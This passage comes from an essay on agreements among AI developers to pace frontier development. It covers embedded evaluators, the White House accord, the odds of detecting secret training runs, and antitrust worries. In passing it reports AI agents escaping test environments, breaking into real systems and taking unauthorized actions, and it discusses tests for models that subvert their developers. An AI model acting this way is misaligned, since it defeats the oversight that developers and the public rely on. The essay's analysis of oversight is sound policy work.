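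OpenAI has been more cautious. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire, which specialises in looking inside models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each assessor the access it thinks that assessor's study needs. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but the first phase doesn't cover other runs.

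Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. It can publish what it learns by talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

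### Is this like supervising a bank?

METR is only partly comparable to American bank supervisors, who work for the government and can't be dismissed by the bank. The government can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few people, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and isn't independent enough. METR itself has disclosed ties close enough that an accountant with similar ones might have to refuse an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

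Gyges is right about the evaluators' authority, and this seems the most serious of the three complaints. More staff and stricter rules on conflicts of interest would help with the other two. The evaluators can still be useful, because a company that threw them out after a bad report would have to explain why, and METR has criticised its hosts before. But an agreement between rivals should not let each company choose its own inspector and dismiss it at will. A common fund could pay the evaluators, and a company could be required to get consent from the other signatories, or from a government, before replacing them.

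Authority isn't enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. They had seen many of the problems but had been too slow to force the bank to fix them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly argues that embedded evaluations at AI companies may achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions about development.

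Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, has a more basic objection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk about auditing, because an auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to test it. AI companies don't usually make standardised claims about safety, and nobody has a settled method for telling whether a powerful model would try to escape human control.

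Apollo's approach is to have the developer state claims that an outsider could disprove. It will examine four such claims at OpenAI: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that hard testing doesn't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These are much better than a general assurance, but three of them assert that something is absent, and an evaluator can miss it even after a long search.

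Cotra's objection is weaker for simpler promises, such as waiting 14 days before using a new model for research or not training a model past an agreed limit. These promises are about what people and computers do, so an evaluator with the right records can check them without needing a theory of alignment. Developers would be sensible to start with promises like these.

### The White House accord

The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have accepted a weaker form of checking. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, which Trump signed on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It asks companies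 that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including biological, chemical and cyber risks, and make sure that models don't break into systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
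4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord had no dates until members of the government's task force met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. In a softer commitment, the companies "will aim to have" a board committee meet by that day to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

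The accord's measures have no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

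The accord's main weakness as an agreement about danger is that each company designs the controls its auditor will check. An auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as the company intended. The four layers also don't identify any capability as too dangerous to build, or require anyone to wait. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, and those meetings could fill both gaps. Standards on testing would raise few legal problems, but a standard on when companies must stop would need one of the legal routes described above.

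California law could give such promises some force, because it would bind a large developer to any of the accord's commitments that it wrote into its published safety framework. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies. They can also change a framework whenever they like, as long as they publish the new version with their reasons.

### When does cheating pay?

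In the two-developer game, each company had to guess whether its rival would be cautious. Inspections can replace some of the guessing, and they don't have to be perfect. Suppose that a company which secretly breaks a limit gains three months on its rivals if nobody notices. If it is found out, it loses six, because its rivals stop holding back and it has to suspend its own work. (The numbers are invented.) With a probability d of detection, the company can expect to gain

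3(1 − d) − 6d = 3 − 9d months

This is negative when d is above one third. In general, cheating has a negative expected value when the chance of detection exceeds the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

The size of the loss matters as much as the quality of the inspection. If getting caught only brings bad press that sets the company back half a month, which is roughly the position under a voluntary accord, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is above 86%. The six-month figure also assumes that the company gives up its gain when caught, but people can't forget what they learned from a forbidden training run. If the company keeps its three-month gain and then loses six months, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to one half. A good agreement would therefore make the company delete the model, or hold it back for longer than the time it gained.

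False accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest company one time in ten, and it suffers the same six-month loss, it loses 0.6 months on average. Inspectors then have to catch cheats more than 40% of the time.

Can an evaluator reach such figures? Take the model with 500 billion parameters from the section on measures, whose training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run needs about 35,000 chips for a month. That's a lot of hardware, but for a company with a million chips it is only 3.5% of the total. Someone watching the data centre's electricity use would probably miss it. An evaluator with access to the computing logs has a much better chance. Suppose she picks 12 chip-hours from that month at random and has the company trace each one to its project. The chance that at least one belongs to the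 secret run is

1 − 0.965¹² ≈ 35%

That is just enough to make cheating unprofitable in the first example. If the company can disguise the run well enough to fool her half the time, she needs about twice as many samples. That is still a modest amount of work, if the logs are complete and unaltered.

Several things make breaches harder to detect. Reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic data can look like ordinary research, and a company may split a forbidden run into smaller jobs. AI agents now do much of the work, so fewer people need to know about a forbidden run. An evaluator may have access to only part of the company. METR's first study at OpenAI will cover the largest reinforcement learning run, so a breach in a different run would fall outside it. Some breaches require almost no training. A company that promised a 14-day wait could break the promise by asking the new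 model for research ideas, which would leave a trace only in the records of who used the model and for what.

Product releases and employees also make breaches easier to detect. A company eventually wants to sell what it has made, and people are likely to ask questions if a released model is much better than its declared training would explain. Employees also change companies and talk to each other. Suppose the evaluators have a 20% chance of finding a breach and there is an independent 20% chance that an employee reports it. The combined chance of detection is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, again just over the threshold. If employees are too frightened to speak, the chance falls back to 20% and a company gains by cheating.

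Evaluators also have to be able to report a breach to the people who would respond to it. If an evaluator can tell only the company's own board, the breach may get corrected, but rivals will go on trusting a promise that the company has already broken. Whatever else a company can remove from an evaluator's report, it should never be able to remove the statement of whether it has kept the agreement.

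### What happened to earlier promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made the most generous promise of any of these companies, which was to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. The Charter suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but doesn't specify who would estimate that chance. Felstead remarks that the Charter sets no fixed criteria that OpenAI could be accused of changing. The promise also raises a legal problem. OpenAI may decide on its own to stop competing, but it would realistically need the rival's consent to assist it, and the two companies would then have an agreement to restrict output.

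OpenAI isn't known to have decided that any rival qualifies. It would be reasonable to ask the company which rivals could qualify and what would convince it.

Companies have also written exceptions into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google's framework also lets Google consider rivals' weaker safeguards. The companies reason that holding back achieves little once another developer's system poses the same danger.

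For help with pathogens, that reasoning has some merit, because a criminal will use whichever model answers. It is much weaker for loss of control. A rival's poor monitoring of its agents doesn't make it safer for a company to monitor its own poorly, and two companies with runaway agents are worse than one. A common agreement could allow exceptions for pathogens but not for loss of control. Even for pathogens, it should have an outsider confirm that the rival's model is as dangerous as the company thinks, since each company has an interest in believing it.

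In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its most important promise, a 2023 commitment to pause unilaterally if adequate safeguards weren't ready. It argued that if a careful developer stops alone, the less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This reasoning, which also makes both players race in the small game, isn't foolish, but Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. Critics could fairly conclude that Anthropic kept the promise only until doing so might have put it at a disadvantage. In November the organisers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision.

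Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, alone and without being obliged to. So the company is still capable of restraint, but it no longer promises it in advance. In a race that promise matters a good deal, because rivals can't plan around restraint they learn about only when it happens.

The companies have kept some other promises better. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and METR's were in place by mid-October. OpenAI has delivered part of what Altman pledged that month, and Mowshowitz hopes the current programme will lead to the rest. There are too few cases for firm conclusions, but the companies seem to keep promises that they can carry out quickly and that don't threaten their competitive position. Their more demanding promises have been vague, conditional or temporary.

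A promise lasts longer if its text names the trigger and the person who decides whether it has been met, and requires the company to give notice before withdrawing. With a notice period of 90 days, for example, a company that discovered it was ahead couldn't leave the agreement immediately, and its rivals would have three months to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its departure.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

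Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper in which researchers from competing companies agreed on the value of readable reasoning.

The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports two accounts that are hard to reconcile. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In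 a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, particularly since a leak about training methods could speed up its rivals. The researchers may also have broken a rule, and the rule or the punishment may have been a bad one. Whatever the truth, other employees will have noticed that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving an outside evaluator, and some will be more careful about what they tell the next evaluator.

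Five weeks later OpenAI signed its agreements with the four assessors, METR among them. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Under the rule on conversations with staff, Apollo cannot publish a problem it hears about from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds its own proof. This protects the company from rumours, but an employee who takes the risk of speaking may see nothing come of it.

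California's law protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people with authority inside the company. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients. Developers could fix this in the agreement itself by naming the evaluators staff may speak to freely, listing the few secrets staff may not share even with them, and letting someone outside the company review any dismissal that follows such a conversation.

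## What an agreement could and could not prevent

Even if every member kept the agreement, it would prevent only some of the harm that people fear from AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between misaligned systems, human misuse, failures inside organisations and careless competition, and warn that blocking one route to catastrophe may leave others open. The table sorts the main harms by what an agreement could do about them.

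| Kind of harm | Example | Likely effect of an agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careless release under pressure | A company skips a safeguard because a rival is about to launch | Prevents much of it |
| Known hazard that one developer missed | Agents reach the internet from a test that staff thought was sealed | Prevents much of it, if warnings are quick |
| Error that all developers share | Every company's test overlooks the same ability | Prevents little; a common test could make it worse |
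| Action by outsiders | A company that never signed publishes a dangerous open-weight model | Delays it |
| Misuse of released models | A hostile state plans attacks with a commercial chatbot | Helps if the model runs on the company's computers |
| Abuse of power by members | A company's leaders use a secret model for political ends | Prevents little unless the members plan for it |

### Careless releases and missed warnings

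Much of the pressure to release a model too soon comes from rivals that would probably join the agreement. If they have to meet the same conditions, a company that spends another month on its filters doesn't lose a month of sales to them. Developers have already shown some restraint without an agreement. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic limited its own use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The company had earlier moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A joint agreement could copy this rule, because a pause is more useful if it lasts until the work is done instead of ending on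 a fixed date.

Other pressures would remain. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, so a long slowdown would alarm many people besides the companies' investors. If the agreement covered only public releases, developers could also keep racing to build models they don't release.

An agreement can also help when one company knows of a hazard that another has missed. Johnson writes that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of their test environments, and some broke into real systems. An early warning could have helped all of these companies. But somebody has to notice the problem and take it seriously, and Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's agents had their message board for months. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September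 the public learned of another cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, which had happened before the one on Hugging Face.

### When everyone relies on the same test

Suppose three developers have each trained a model with the same dangerous ability, and each developer's own test has an independent 10% chance of missing it. The chance that all three tests find it is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the chance that at least one misses it is 27.1%. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the developers instead use one common test that fails 10% of the time, they all find the ability or all miss it, so the chance that at least one misses it and the chance that all three miss it are both 10%.

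Whether the common test is an improvement depends on the danger. One open-weight model that helps novices make a pathogen is enough to cause the harm, so the relevant risk is that at least one developer misses the ability. The common test cuts that risk from 27.1% to 10%. For other dangers, one developer's discovery would be enough to alert the rest, so the relevant risk is that every developer misses the danger, which the common test makes a hundred times as likely.

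Developers don't have to choose between the two. They can add the common test to their own, and they can tell each other what they find:

| Arrangement | At least one developer misses it | All three miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate tests | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| One common test | 10% | 10% |
| Common test plus separate tests | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| Separate tests, with findings shared | 0.1% | 0.1% |
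| Common test plus separate tests, with findings shared | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the third row, a developer misses the ability only if the common test and its own test both fail, so the chance that at least one developer misses it is 0.1 × 27.1%. The last two rows assume that a developer who hears of a rival's finding looks again and finds the same ability in its own model. On these numbers, sharing findings helps more than sharing a test. The developers would still need a common test, because rivals can't check each other's results if everyone measures something different.

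More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, four independent tests will together flag about 18.5% of them. A single alarm should therefore lead to a closer look rather than an automatic halt for every member.

The 0.1% figure is optimistic because the developers' tests are unlikely to be fully independent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures can become correlated when institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. AI companies train on similar text, hire some of the same outside testers, and use AI to review transcripts that are too long for people to read. A dangerous model that passes one test will often pass similar ones, so the tests should differ in kind. One team could study behaviour, another could look inside the model, and a third could search computing logs for what the model did outside tests. It would also be sensible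 to pay someone to look for flaws in the common test.

If the developers are wrong about what is worth testing, the tests won't correct that mistake. The biologists at Asilomar, for example, agreed on careful containment rules but left out deliberate misuse. An agreement could guard against such mistakes by requiring publication of the views of members and evaluators who disagree with the rest.

### Developers who never signed

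Suppose the followers are six months behind and the leaders agree to slow to half speed. If the followers work independently and keep progressing at the leaders' old rate, the gap closes by half a month every month, and they catch up in 12 months. By then the leaders have made six months' progress instead of 12, so the agreement has delayed the frontier by six months.

However sharply the leaders slow down, they cannot by themselves gain more time than the followers' lag. If they stopped completely, independent followers six months behind would catch up in six months, so the delay would still be six months.

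The estimates given earlier put the lag at four to nine months. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's top models were behind by "several months or more", and that limited access to computing power was holding Chinese companies back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

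Followers may not be independent, though. Some of them use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If a follower gets a share c of its progress in this way, that share should slow down when the leaders do. With a lag of L months and the leaders at half speed, the followers catch up after

2L / (1 − c) months

| Lag | Independent followers | A quarter of progress from copying | Half of progress from copying |
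| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 8 months | 11 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 24 months | 36 months |

In every case the delay to the frontier is half the time shown. An agreement therefore gains more time if the followers depend heavily on the leaders.

It is hard to tell how much of a company's progress comes from copying other developers' models. American developers have accused DeepSeek of distilling theirs, but the accusation doesn't show how much, if anything, DeepSeek gained from copying, so we can't use it to tell which column of the table is closest to the truth.

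The formula also assumes that copying slows as soon as the leaders do, but followers could keep learning for some time from models the leaders have already released, so they would probably catch up sooner than the table suggests. The leaders could also try to prevent copying. If half of the followers' progress depends on copying and the leaders block it completely, the followers also drop to half speed and the six-month gap stays the same. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind because of it. That would fit the longer estimate of the lag from November, but it is one reader's impression. Stolen weights, by contrast, would close the gap immediately.

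The followers may not want to overtake the leaders, either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China would accept weaker models for about ten years while it catches up in chip production, and try to win on applications such as manufacturing. But a government that has planned for second place might change its mind if the leaders slowed down. Anthropic, which argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, warns against making it easier for China to catch up.

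An agreement that only slows the leading developers would not stop the spread of abilities their models already have. If a closed model on sale today could help a novice make a pathogen, an open-weight model with the same ability might follow in four to nine months, whatever the leaders do next. Governments could use those months to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Preventing the open-weight release would require an agreement that also includes the developers behind the leaders.

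Lifland (2026) goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and the American lead is far shorter than that. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. IFP suggests starting more modestly, with countries that have national AI institutes working together on guidelines and the technical means to verify them. Chinese institutions have recommended some of the same precautions as American developers, so such talks could start from those.

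### What Anthropic's six-week delay gains

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has slowed down by moving the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

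Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well be substantial for Anthropic's position in the race, but Lifland and his colleagues estimate a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. They think this estimate is slightly too low. A delay of 2.5 days would be about 6% of the six weeks.

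Most of the time gained by postponing a training run is lost because research continues. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff and AI agents can keep improving existing models through reinforcement learning and looking for better ways to pretrain. The postponed run can then use whatever they have found. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an "overhang" and think that nearly every way of slowing AI creates one.

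The forecasters expect more from waiting periods before a new model is allowed to help with research. A waiting period applies to every new model, whereas Anthropic has postponed pretraining only once. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the median delays are about two months for the first and 3.5 to 5 months for the second. The figures for the longer wait are generous, because Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

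All these numbers come from a model of how fast AI will speed up its own development, and the people who built it recently changed their forecasts a great deal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect fully automated AI research in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows it down. Not long before, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed because METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, but METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace plausible. The estimate of two to three days is therefore a rough guide at best, although the reason for expecting a small effect doesn't depend on the exact speed.

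Counting days also leaves out the better security that Anthropic wanted the time for. If it keeps a thief from copying the next model, it could preserve a lead of several months. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since a company that had just finished pretraining some models might spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check this by comparing the computing logs with the company's earlier plans.

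If all the developers postponed pretraining by six weeks and did nothing else differently, dangerous capabilities would probably still arrive only a few days late. But no company would lose its place, so they could wait longer and stop some of the research too. A company that stops alone can't hold the frontier back for long. If its nearest rival is one month behind, the rival takes the lead after a month. Anthropic made the same point, saying that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is".

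AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, as the simplest option, a mandatory pause for all American developers on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. A six-week pause under this rule should delay progress by much closer to six weeks, because researchers would have no computing power for experiments, though they could still think of ideas to try afterwards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also wants the companies to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.

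### Models people already have

An agreement about future models leaves the existing ones in use. The headlines Hendrix collected from one week in September include Anthropic's statements that Iran had used the company's AI to target US Navy warships, that the Houthis in Yemen had used it to try to build ballistic missiles, and that the company had blocked a possible attempt to make biological weapons.

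Anthropic could find such cases because people use Claude through servers that the company can monitor. It can ban a user or tighten a filter at any time, but the user may then try a competitor. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 50% chance of stopping a particular criminal, who tries them one after another. His chance of getting what he wants from at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the first company to catch him warns the others, and they all ban him, his chance falls to 50%. Real criminals can open accounts under new names, so the benefit would be smaller. Companies would also need rules to protect people banned by mistake.

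Nobody can ban a user who runs a model on their own computer. A released open-weight model can also become more dangerous over time, as people train it further or give it better tools. Before release, developers should therefore test what the model can do after a skilled team has removed its safeguards and trained it further, and leave a safety margin for later improvements. For models that are already public, developers can only help people defend themselves.

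### Abuse of power by the members

A model can have exactly the aims its developer intended and still be dangerous, because the developer may want to use it to spy on critics or help a politician stay in office. Such a model could pass every test for misalignment. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower danger, in which people hand over more and more decisions, with no single disaster to alert them, until they can't realistically take those decisions back.

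A badly designed agreement could make abuse more likely. If members postponed public releases by six months but kept training and using new models internally, they would have six more months with abilities that nobody else had. The limits should therefore also apply to internal use. Members should tell an outside body what their most capable unreleased models can do and who is using them. The embedded evaluators could look for suspicious orders from a company's leaders as well as suspicious behaviour by its models.

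Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would give people less to fear from any one company. But more parties would have to keep the agreement, and in the race models, adding competitors usually raises the risk. There may be no arrangement that is best for both problems.

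Governments could act as a check on the companies. Lifland supports giving the American government the power to block dangerous models. He expects disputed decisions and many other problems, but he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interest against their own. A government could also use this power to favour companies that do what it wants, so Amodei asks for a defined procedure instead of secret decisions.

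### Would the agreement be a cartel?

Companies that agree to slow down would limit supply together, as a cartel does. Critics fear that these companies would keep prices high, protect their lead and write safety rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, because its moral concerns and its self-interest can't be aligned.

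On 18 September 2026, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) contains ChatGPT's analysis of the case. According to that analysis, the plaintiff's best argument is that limits on technological progress work like limits on output, and the hardest thing to prove is that consumers have already suffered. The public evidence suggests coordination but doesn't prove an unlawful cartel.

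Much of the objection doesn't apply to joint testing and warnings, which restrict nobody's output. These measures would also provide most of the protection against missed hazards.

Whether an actual slowdown would entrench the leading developers depends on whom it binds. If only the leaders slow down, they give up their lead. In the example with a six-month lag and independent followers, they lose all of it within a year. This gives them a strong reason to demand that the limits apply to followers as well. An agreement that includes followers would also prevent the most harm, so the risk of entrenchment grows as the agreement becomes more effective.

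Tying the limits to what a model can do would reduce that risk, because a newcomer would face them only once its model was as dangerous as the leaders' models. The cost of compliance could still keep it out. If an audit costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on the audit, while one with $100 million spends 10%. Governments or the largest members could pay for smaller companies' tests. People who don't work for the members should set the thresholds, and the limits should expire unless they are renewed based on fresh evidence.

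Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but a company that wants a law for everyone might also want permission to coordinate until the law exists. It could show it means this by accepting an exemption that ends the day the law takes effect.

Competition can plausibly spread good practices without an agreement when those practices attract staff or customers. Amodei says that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the rejected companies why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But competition discourages slowing down, because the company that does it falls behind. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also requires it to stay near the front, which encourages others to race.

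An agreement should not protect its members from lawsuits. Amodei and Mowshowitz hold that a company that follows the safety rules should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody is harmed.
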